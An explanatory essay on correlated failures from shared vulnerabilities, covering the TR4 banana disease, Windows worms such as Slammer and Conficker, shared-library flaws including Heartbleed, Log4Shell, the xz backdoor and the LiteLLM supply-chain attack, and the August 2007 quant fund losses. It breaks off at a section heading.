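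Ecuador matters most to the trade, since it supplied about 31% of world exports in 2011. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) notice *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026) records a suspected outbreak in September 2025 on a seven-hectare farm in El Oro province. Laboratory tests confirmed TR4 that December. The government declared the outbreak contained and the rest of the country free of the fungus.

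In July 2026 Ecuador's plant health agency confirmed a second case of TR4. *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates contingency plan* places it on a property bordering the first farm, so it may reflect local spread more than a new arrival. A month later, the specialist Freddy Magdama warned in an interview (Zumba, 2026, *Freddy Magdama*) of containment failures and said El Niño could speed up the spread. *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* (Agualongo Cruz, 2026) reports that both sites were still under monitoring in late September. In November foreign experts were training Ecuadorian teams to diagnose plants before symptoms appear.

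TR4 spreads through soil, water and planting material, so it moves far more slowly than the corn blight, which spread on the wind. Cavendish still accounts for more than 99% of banana exports, according to *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish* (Gutiérrez, 2026). *Ex Ante Assessment of Returns on Research Investments* cites a projection that the world could lose 17% of its banana-growing area to TR4 over twenty years. Peter Stedman, sustainability director at the exporter Chiquita, told Gutiérrez that a global wipeout could happen in the next decade or take another hundred years.

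### The search for another replacement

This time exporters have no ready substitute. Growers in Asia use several Cavendish variants that researchers in Taiwan selected from tissue cultures. In 2015 Ploetz judged these the best resistant alternatives for export, but they are only partly resistant. Even the best lose 5 to 15% of their plants in each crop cycle. Farmers in Taiwan can tolerate this because they replant every year. Elsewhere a plantation produces several crops from one planting, and at 10% per cycle about two-fifths of the plants would be gone after five cycles.

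Breeders in Honduras have produced hybrids with better resistance to TR4. Farmers in Africa and Cuba grow bananas from the same programme, but in a comparison with Cavendish, two of its dessert bananas were less sweet and less popular with consumers.

Chiquita is trying to get around the sterility of Cavendish. In 2024 Yelloway, its joint venture with the Dutch company KeyGene, announced Yelloway One, a prototype that resists TR4 and partly resists black Sigatoka, a leaf disease. Chiquita's *Yellowdish, The Fertile Cavendish Breeding Line* (October 2026) announced a fully fertile form of Cavendish, which breeders can cross with resistant bananas. These are the company's own accounts, and neither plant is a finished export variety.

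Stedman told Gutiérrez that shoppers would probably not accept a resistant banana that looked or tasted nothing like Cavendish. Yelloway is therefore breeding for Cavendish's taste, colour and shelf life. If it succeeds, exporters can keep their packing plants and ships, and will still have the same commercial reasons to plant one variety almost everywhere.

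## How did worms spread through Windows computers?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, usually by exploiting a security flaw, without anyone having to open a file. Between 2001 and 2017, five worms each infected tens of thousands to millions of Windows computers. A computer's owner can remove a flaw by installing a patch, an update that fixes software already in use, whereas a banana grower cannot make a living plant resistant. Microsoft had issued a patch before each worm appeared, and the worms spread mostly through machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

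### Five outbreaks

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, traces the word "worm" to two Xerox researchers who in 1982 described harmless programs that moved around a local network doing maintenance. In 1988 a worm that exploited security flaws infected several thousand computers and disrupted communication across the Internet. Few researchers studied worms between then and 2001, when Code Red appeared.

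Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. The first version, in mid-July 2001, infected few computers because every copy tried the same lists of addresses. On 19 July a corrected version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, as Moore, Shannon and Brown found in *Code-Red* (2002). It took sixteen days for most of the infected machines to be fixed, and thousands still had the flaw after six weeks.

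Slammer followed in January 2003 and Blaster that August. Blaster struck 26 days after Microsoft announced the flaw it exploited, and infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week, judging by the machines that probed a block of unused Internet addresses. The true number may have been far higher, since Microsoft said its removal tool helped clean eight million computers in January 2004. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released another worm, Welchia, which tried to patch the flaw on each machine it entered but also caused significant damage.

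Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after the patch. A security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched the following January, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study of the volunteer alliance that fought the worm. The alliance at one point counted 4.6 million infected IP addresses. The number of infected computers could be higher or lower, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*, because a home user may connect from several addresses and a whole company may share one.

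Conficker's author could send new instructions to infected machines through web domains that changed every day. The alliance blocked these instructions by registering the domains first, 250 a day. The author adapted by releasing a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, and the alliance adapted in turn and blocked most of those too.

In May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry locked computers and demanded payment to unlock them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening. In England it locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts were not infected but still had disruption, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution.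 The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the patch. Only a minority ran the outdated Windows XP. The health service's technology body had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April.

### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a related product. A patch for the flaw had been available for about six months. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic that reached monitored parts of the Internet. They found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

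Slammer spread quickly because it was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to contact each address and get an answer before it could send itself, so it spent most of its time waiting. Only the capacity of the infected machine's Internet connection limited Slammer's speed. Early in the outbreak, each copy tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second, and the fastest copy the researchers observed tried 26,000.

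The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum because many copies of the worm never probed the addresses that the researchers were watching. Mistakes in the code that picked random addresses limited each copy to part of the Internet.

Slammer did its damage through its traffic, which filled network links and crashed equipment. It did not delete or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. This is a clear case of coupling, because even a computer with no flaw could lose its connection when an infected computer filled the link they shared.

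Network operators reacted quickly by the standards of the time, and many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could.

### How fast does a worm grow?

Epidemiologists have a simple model for a disease that spreads by random contact, and it describes worms like Code Red and Slammer well. Suppose that each infected machine tries r addresses a second, chosen at random. The Internet of the time had 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines, each try finds one with probability N/2³². Each copy therefore finds vulnerable machines at a rate of

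K = rN / 2³²

per second. Some of those machines already have the worm. If i is the infected share of vulnerable machines, only a fraction 1 − i of the finds are new, so the infected share grows at the rate

di/dt = K·i(1 − i)

At the start, the infected fraction i is close to zero, so 1 − i is close to one and the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/K seconds. Growth slows once most of the machines the worm finds are already infected.

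For Slammer, r was about 4,000 and N about 75,000, so the model gives K ≈ 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a preliminary analysis by the same researchers, reported a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, during the first minute. The model would give 8.5 seconds if there were 88,000 vulnerable machines, which fits the view that 75,000 was an undercount.

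The model fails later in the outbreak, when Slammer's own traffic slowed its spread. At 4,000 tries a second each, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million tries a second, but the total peaked at about 55 million after three minutes because the networks could carry no more. The model also describes an average outbreak, and chance matters while only a few machines are infected. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red a hundred times. After four hours, it had reached 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but 80% or more in the worst few runs.

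Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves K and so doubles the doubling time. The worm still reaches almost all the remaining vulnerable machines unless people repair machines while it spreads. If owners clean and patch infected machines at a rate μ, early growth depends on K − μ. The worm dies out only if μ is greater than K, which means that the average infected machine must be repaired before it can infect another. The table applies this to a worm that scans as fast as Slammer, starts on one machine and meets no congestion.

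| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% | Average repair time needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | under 14 seconds |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes | under 29 seconds |
| 7,500 | 1.7 minutes | 27 minutes | under 2.4 minutes |
| 750 | 17 minutes | 3.5 hours | under 24 minutes |

Replacing half of the vulnerable machines with something different would have stopped Slammer only if people had repaired infected machines in less than half a minute. Code Red spread much more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes, but stopping it with half as many vulnerable machines would still have required repairs within about an hour and three quarters. The actual repairs took days or weeks.

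The model also shows why a worm can spread without a dominant product, because K depends on the number of vulnerable machines rather than their market share. Slammer's known victims occupied about one Internet address in 57,000. Hundreds of millions of computers were in use in 2003, so the worm infected fewer than one in a thousand. Moore and colleagues concluded that less popular software was now a worthwhile target for attackers, since a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

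### Why did so many machines stay vulnerable?

Conficker provides the best evidence on repair, because researchers could watch it for years. Infected machines kept trying to contact the domains that the alliance had taken over, and servers there logged each attempt. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these logs to compare 62 countries. The attackers had lost control of most of the infected machines early and later abandoned them, but nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, so it took about eighteen months to halve. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect.

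Conficker could infect Windows XP and Vista but not the newer Windows 7 or other companies' systems, so the comparison also tests whether a more uniform population suffers more. Countries where XP and Vista had a larger share of computers had more infections at the peak, with a correlation of 0.55. But the peaks ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers, and large differences remained after the researchers allowed for the share of vulnerable systems. A country's level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy.

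So two countries could depend on Windows to a similar degree and have very different outbreaks, because owners' habits determined which Windows machines were actually vulnerable.

### The Geer report

Six weeks after Blaster, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that the underlying problem was Microsoft's dominance. They compared the world's computers to a crop. The comparison was still unfamiliar enough that *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003) described "monoculture" as a new term.

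Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers do not help if one attack can reach them all, just as a second pump does not help if it has the same design flaw as the first. They argued that only a mix of different systems offers protection. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so most computers lacked this protection. The danger was also growing, because most new computers went to ordinary users who knew little about defending them.

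Geer and colleagues did not think patches would solve this. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days in 2003, and some patches introduced new flaws. They expected ordinary users who did not understand patching to fall behind, along with operators of critical systems who could not risk a change that might break something. They noted that Slammer had exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months.

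Geer and colleagues also blamed Microsoft's practice of tying its programs closely to Windows and to each other, which made it hard for customers to leave and made the code more complex. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and inferred that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws.

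This is the weakest step in the report, because it rests on a rule of thumb rather than a count of flaws. It is also separate from the case against monoculture, since a dominant system with very few flaws would still be a monoculture. More flaws would raise p, the chance that a given computer fails, but the case against monoculture is about ρ, how strongly the failures are correlated.

Geer and colleagues rejected the idea of splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company because that would create two monopolies. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the interfaces between its programs so that competitors could replace them, and to make it offer Office and other products on rival systems such as Linux. They also wanted users to be able to sue over harm from security flaws. Their most specific proposal was to cap any operating system at 50% of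 the installed base in a government or a critical industry, which they wrote "would moot monoculture risk".

That claim is too strong. Going from 94% to 50% would cut the number of vulnerable Windows machines by a little less than half, and the table shows how little that slows a fast worm. The limit would have had a different benefit, which Geer and colleagues also had in mind: about half the computers in each critical industry would have been immune to any given Windows worm. How much that helps depends on what the uninfected computers can still do. A hospital whose records are on infected computers may have to close anyway, and Slammer cut off uninfected computers by flooding the network with traffic.

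### What did the critics say?

Some of the criticism concerned the report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* pointed out that the association's members included direct competitors of Microsoft, such as Sun Microsystems and Oracle, and that it had supported antitrust investigations of the company. The association said that the seven had reached their conclusions independently. The security firm @stake dismissed its chief technical officer, Daniel Geer, over the report. None of this shows that the argument was wrong. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a security risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory".

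Microsoft's defenders often argued that attackers go after whatever most people use, and would write worms for Linux if it had 94% of the market. This is a fair answer to the charge that Microsoft's programmers were unusually careless, but it supports the case against monoculture because, if so, a system's dominance puts its users in more danger. The effect seems to have limits, since Slammer's author found a good target in a database program that few people had heard of.

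Cost was a more serious objection. In *CCIA Microsoft report*, a series of replies to Geer and colleagues, Carroll (2003) pointed to the savings from a standard platform. An organisation with two operating systems has to train staff and test software on both, and keep up with two sets of patches. The NHS found even one operating system hard to manage. Before WannaCry, its technology body had inspected cyber-security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

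One of the seven, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, later shared some of these doubts. In a 2010 essay he wrote that the monoculture argument underestimated the cost of diversity, and that one operating system secured by experts is safer than two run by people with less expertise. He also thought that computers running the same system are less alike than potatoes of one variety, because they have different firewalls, patches and settings. Two operating systems also provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties that farmers grow in South America.

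Schneier's other point was that a network is often only as secure as its weakest part. Whether a second system helps therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an office splits its computers evenly between two equally flawed systems. Each worm can now disable only half the computers, but twice as many worms can disable some of them. If the office can keep working with half its machines, it is better off. But an attacker who wants to steal a file that every machine can open needs to infect only one, and the second system provides another way in.

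Governments never imposed the 50% limit. Engineers have since found ways to make copies of the same program differ, such as randomising how each copy arranges its memory. Automatic updates also mean that patches are installed sooner, but they let a faulty update reach every machine at once, as happened with the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

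## How do different systems fail together through shared code?

An organisation that replaces half its Windows computers with something else may still have the same code on all of them. Programmers build most software from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common jobs such as encrypting or compressing files. Many libraries are open source, so anyone can read and use the code for free. A printer, a mail server and a bank's website can contain the same library even if different companies made them. A flaw in that library makes all of them vulnerable, much as Texas cytoplasm made corn hybrids from competing seed companies vulnerable.

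### Direct and indirect dependencies

A dependency is a piece of software that another program needs in order to run. Suppose a payroll program uses a package that produces reports, and the report package uses a logging library, which records what a program does. The report package is a direct dependency of the payroll program, because the payroll developers chose it. The logging library is an indirect dependency, because it came with the report package, and the payroll developers may not know they have it. A hotel's booking system may contain the same library because its database package uses it.

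Indirect dependencies also slow repairs. If the logging library has a flaw, the people who maintain it release a corrected version. The developers of the report package have to adopt that version before the payroll developers can adopt a corrected report package. If each update takes two weeks, a program five levels above the library gets the fix after ten weeks, and its users still have to install it.

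A small calculation shows how much one shared library matters. Suppose that in a given year each of two products has a chance a of failing because of its own code, and that a flaw in their shared library makes both fail with probability q. If these events are independent, each product fails with probability p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q), and the definition of failure correlation gives

ρ = q(1 − a) / p ≈ q / (q + a)

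The correlation is therefore roughly the library's share of each product's total risk. With a = 4% and q = 1%, ρ is about 0.19. Both products fail in the same year about once in 86 years, compared with once in 400 if their failures were independent, even though the library is the only code they share.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between computers, including traffic to many websites whose addresses begin with "https". In March 2012 its maintainers released a version with a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and the second sends it back. Each message includes its own length, but OpenSSL did not check whether that length was correct. If the stated length was too large, the reply also contained up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the second computer's memory,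 possibly including passwords or the secret keys that prove a site's identity. The maintainers fixed the flaw by adding a length check.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites had installed the fix before anyone could test them. Netcraft, an Internet monitoring company, found the heartbeat feature switched on at 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its survey.

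The vulnerable products had little in common apart from OpenSSL. They included the web servers Apache and Nginx, the database MySQL and the Bitcoin software. Durumeric and colleagues also identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, among them printers from four manufacturers, security cameras, firewalls and a till system for pizza shops. Microsoft's web server did not have the flaw, but the researchers found 195 sites running it that were vulnerable because other equipment handled their encryption.

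Neel Mehta, a security specialist at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later, and OpenSSL's maintainers released a corrected version on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before that date in the network traffic they examined, but the first attempts came within a day of the announcement.

All of the 100 most popular sites installed the fix within 48 hours. Among the top million, the share of encrypted sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5% two days after the announcement to 3.1% eight weeks later, with most of the improvement in the first two weeks. When the researchers contacted the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, those operators installed the fix at a rate 47% higher than a comparison group.

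After installing the fix, a site still had to get a new certificate (the file that proves its identity) with a new key and cancel the old one, because a stolen key would otherwise keep working. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the same key. Owners of certificates that require stricter identity checks did better, but *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that weeks later they still had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable ones. The flaw itself eventually became rare. In January 2017, Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2017), tested servers for the country's 1.5 million web domains and found hardly any that were still vulnerable.

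### Log4Shell

Log4j is a logging library for programs written in Java. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw known as Log4Shell to July 2013, when the volunteers who maintained Log4j accepted a new feature from a member of the public. The feature let Log4j treat part of the text it was logging as an instruction to fetch something from another computer, instead of just recording the text. Programs often log text that strangers send them, so a stranger could make a vulnerable program fetch and run harmful code.

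An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. The maintainers worked on the repair in public, as open-source projects usually do. On 9 December, a day before the repair's official release, a Chinese security firm that had analysed a test version of it posted about the flaw on social media. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had discovered the flaw by analysing the test version, but could not confirm this. Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, and the maintainers had to issue four corrected versions in less than three weeks.

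Nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j. Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, and at first counted 35,863 affected packages, over 8% of the total. It lowered the count to a little over 17,000, or about 4%, after learning that only one of Log4j's two main parts had the flaw. Even the lower share is twice what a published flaw in Java packages affects on average.

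In the first count, only about 7,000 packages used Log4j directly. More than 80% of the packages counted depended on it indirectly, most often five levels down and sometimes nine. Java developers usually specify the exact version of each package, so a fix has to move up the chain one developer at a time. JavaScript developers often accept any newer compatible version, so their programs get fixes quickly, but Google noted that they also get new problems this way.

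One US federal department spent 33,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work for one person, protecting its networks from attacks through Log4j. The damage was still smaller than many experts had predicted. As of July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although many organisations did not record such attacks. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

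That forecast still looks reasonable. According to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025), developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13% of those downloads were vulnerable versions. The share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. Sonatype has the full download records because it runs Maven Central, but it also sells tools for managing dependencies. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times.

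### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidents, but in 2024 someone deliberately added a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) to the compression library xz. This was a supply chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software before its users receive it (The Intercept, 2024).

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with help from others and maintained its library without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a person using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes in October 2021. The next year, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that health problems had limited the work and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and began publishing the releases in March 2023.

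The release of 24 February 2024 contained the backdoor, which targeted OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz. However, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, a set of programs that manages a Linux computer, and systemd used xz. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this modification, so the backdoor could not reach OpenSSH on them.

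Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using an unusual amount of processing power and taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He announced the cause on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a day after warning Debian and other Linux developers privately. Few versions of Linux contained the bad releases of xz by then, and most of those were test versions. Debian had adopted the latest bad release on 27 March and went back to an older release the next day.

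The discovery was lucky, but the backdoor might not have lasted long anyway. On 5 March systemd's developers had accepted a change that removed the link to xz, as part of an effort to reduce dependencies. Once that change reached Linux users, the backdoor could no longer have reached OpenSSH by this route.

### Why accidents and sabotage need different repairs

| Case | Cause | Time before discovery | Discovery to first remedy | Remedy |
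|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Accident | 2 years | 17 days | Newer version |
| Log4Shell | Accident | 8 years | 16 days | Newer version |
| xz | Sabotage | 5 weeks | Same day | Older version |

People who update slowly stay exposed to old accidental flaws for longer, but they were safe from the xz backdoor and may also avoid recent accidental flaws. For example, servers that still ran a version of OpenSSL from before March 2012 did not have Heartbleed. No single updating speed is therefore best. Waiting a few days before installing a routine release gives others time to notice a problem, but waiting is dangerous when the release repairs a flaw that attackers already know about.

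A library's popularity attracts saboteurs, as it attracts people who write worms. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of xz, which would make little sense for a library that hardly anyone used. But popularity does not make a programmer more likely to make a mistake such as forgetting a length check.

All three libraries had few maintainers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed was disclosed, volunteers ran Log4j, and Collin was doing most of the work on xz alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that someone with the right security experience could have spotted the Log4j flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for a security review. The shortage also gave the xz attacker a way in, because an overworked maintainer had good reason to welcome a capable helper.

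The shortage persists partly because maintainers of free software generally do not know who uses it, so they cannot bill or warn users. Companies also do not pay for a library they do not know they have. Those that do know can wait for someone else to pay, since a safer library benefits their competitors just as much. Seed companies had the same reason not to go back to removing tassels from corn.

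The board recommended better tools for making a "software bill of materials", a list of all the packages in a product. Such a list would have saved organisations many of the hours they spent looking for Log4j. It would not have revealed the flaw, and someone would still have had to write and install the fix.

### One library between many AI models

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use AI models from many companies. A developer can switch from one company's model to another's without rewriting the program, for instance when the first is unavailable. But the program depends on LiteLLM whichever model it uses.

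On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of packages for the programming language Python. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they contained code to search a computer for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and send them to the attackers. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The day after the attack, Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned readers of the mailing list on which Freund had announced the xz backdoor.

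The attackers appear to have got in through another shared component, a security scanner called Trivy that had already been compromised. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system, which tests and publishes new versions. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three contributing causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lasting publishing passwords where any step could read them. The compromised scanner thus gave the attackers the means to publish under LiteLLM's name.

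Specifying exact version numbers had slowed the Log4j repair, but it protected people this time. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made server package were safe because it specified the version of every dependency. Those most at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version. Some may never have chosen LiteLLM, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, installed it as an indirect dependency.

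Having several model suppliers would not have helped an affected company. A program that switches between three suppliers needs an access key for each, and it often keeps all three on the same computer. The malicious code could have stolen them together, and LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on their systems. This did not require the models to share a flaw, although they may have some components in common. A second supplier is still useful if one company's service stops or its model makes a particular mistake.

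LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, using a new build system with separate environments. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to use short-lived passwords and to wait before adopting new versions of other packages. LiteLLM did not give the number of victims in its notice, so the harm is hard to judge. LiteLLM is a company's product, not the work of unpaid volunteers. The company may still have been short of security staff, since the post that explained the attack also advertised for a security engineer.

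### Can repairs keep up with AI searches?

AI can also find accidental flaws in shared code before attackers do. In November 2024 Google announced that AI-assisted testing had found 26 flaws in open-source projects. One was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for about twenty years, so it had survived the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. In January 2026 OpenSSL's maintainers announced fixes for twelve more flaws, all found by the security company AISLE with an AI system.

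OpenSSL's maintainers learned of the flaw that Google announced in 2024 and fixed it about a month later. Fixed versions often take longer to come into use. Sonatype found that a safer version already existed for about 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded in 2025, and that only about 0.5% of components had no fix at all. Google had earlier checked Java packages affected by critical flaws and found that developers had fixed fewer than half of them.

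Finding flaws faster does not shorten this delay, and it gives developers more updates to install. Each published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, as the test version of the Log4j fix may have done. Using AI to search a library for flaws makes it safer for people who update promptly, but it may put others at greater risk until they update.

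## Why did quantitative funds lose money together in August 2007?

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable investment funds in the United States lost much of their value, although the stock market ended the week slightly higher. The funds held similar shares, and the most likely explanation is that one or more of them sold quickly and moved prices against the rest. Nobody had attacked the funds, and their losses did not require a shared flaw like those found in computers that use the same software library.

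### How a market-neutral fund works

The funds were hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people under looser rules than ordinary funds. Quantitative funds, or "quants", use computer models to choose investments. Many of those that lost money in 2007 were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares that their models favoured and sold short an equal value of shares that their models did not. To sell a share short, a fund borrows it, sells it, and later buys it back to return it to the lender, so it gains if the price falls. If the whole market drops by 5%, a market-neutral fund loses roughly as much on the shares it owns as it gains on those it has shorted. It makes money only if the shares it owns do better than the shares it has shorted.

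The difference between the two groups' returns is usually small, so funds enlarge it with leverage, holding positions worth more than their own capital. Suppose a fund with $25 million of capital owns $100 million of shares and has shorted another $100 million. Its positions add up to $200 million, so its leverage is 8:1. If the shares it owns do 1% better than the shares it has shorted, it earns $1 million, or 4% of its capital, and if they do 1% worse, it loses the same amount.

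### The week of 6 August

Trouble started outside the stock market in June 2007, when two funds run by the bank Bear Stearns collapsed because of losses on mortgages. In July the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value. The quantitative funds mostly held ordinary shares, which are easy to trade. But they lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on both days. Their losses continued on Thursday, when the index fell by almost 3%. On Friday most of the price movements that had hurt them reversed.

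By Wednesday, one fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18% for the month. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% that week. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would be extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so Goldman had more likely misjudged the risk than been unlucky.

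### A simulation in place of the funds' records

Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had to study the week from outside. Khandani was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lo was a finance professor there who also worked at an investment firm. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007), they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy and checked whether it would have lost money on the same days as the real funds.

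Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The amount it holds of share i is

wᵢ = −(1/N)(Rᵢ − Rₘ)

where N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and Rₘ is the average return of all N shares on that day. Suppose the average share rose by 1%. The strategy shorts a share that rose by 3%, and buys the same amount of one that fell by 1%, because each was two percentage points from the average. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so the purchases and short sales are equal.

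The strategy makes money when shares that have moved unusually far move back the next day. They often do, since someone selling a lot of a share quickly can push its price down temporarily. Whoever buys it then is acting as a market-maker, a trader who stands ready to take the other side of other people's trades, and profits from the rebound. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction for days, as they may when someone is selling a large portfolio in stages. Its losses are therefore a useful sign of such sales.

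Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to more than 3,600 American shares. The table gives its return at leverage of 2:1 and 8:1. They treat 2:1 as unleveraged because American rules allow most investors that much leverage.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
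| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy's unleveraged loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations, measured against its 2006 returns. At 8:1 leverage, it lost more than a quarter of its capital in those three days. With daily compounding, a fund that kept all its positions would have finished the week down about 5.5%. A fund that halved them on Thursday night would have finished down about 15%, because it would have missed half of Friday's rebound.

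### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that the losses began with the sudden sale ("unwinding") of one or more large market-neutral portfolios. The seller may have been a firm that also owned mortgage investments. Firms take several days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so some may have only just discovered their July mortgage losses. Mortgage investments were hard to sell by then, and a firm that needed cash could raise it faster by selling shares.

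The sale pushed down the prices of the shares the portfolio owned and pushed up those it had shorted. Other funds with similar positions lost money on both. Some had to cut their positions because they had reached their lenders' limits, and others did so out of caution. Their trades moved prices further in the same direction.

A small example shows why leverage matters. Funds A and B each have $25 million of capital and the same positions, $100 million of shares owned and $100 million shorted. Their lenders cap leverage at 8:1. A has to close all its positions at once, and its trades push the shares it owned down by 2% and the shares it had shorted up by 2%. Without trading, B loses $2 million on each side, a total of 16% of its capital.

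B now has $21 million of capital and holds positions worth $200 million ($98 million owned and $102 million shorted), so its leverage is about 9.5:1. To get back to 8:1, it must close $32 million of positions, leaving $168 million. In general, a fund at its maximum leverage L has to close a fraction Lx of its positions when prices move against it by x. Here that fraction is 8 × 2%, or 16%. If B had held the same positions with a leverage limit of 2:1, it would have closed only 4%, or $8 million.

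If B is the only fund that follows A, the selling soon dies down, because the $32 million B closes is far less than A's $200 million. But seven funds like B would have to close $224 million in total, which would move prices further than A did if prices move in proportion to the amount traded. At 2:1 leverage, it would take 26 funds to move prices that far. When prices recover, B gets back only about 84% of what it lost, because it no longer has all its positions.

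### Timing the sales

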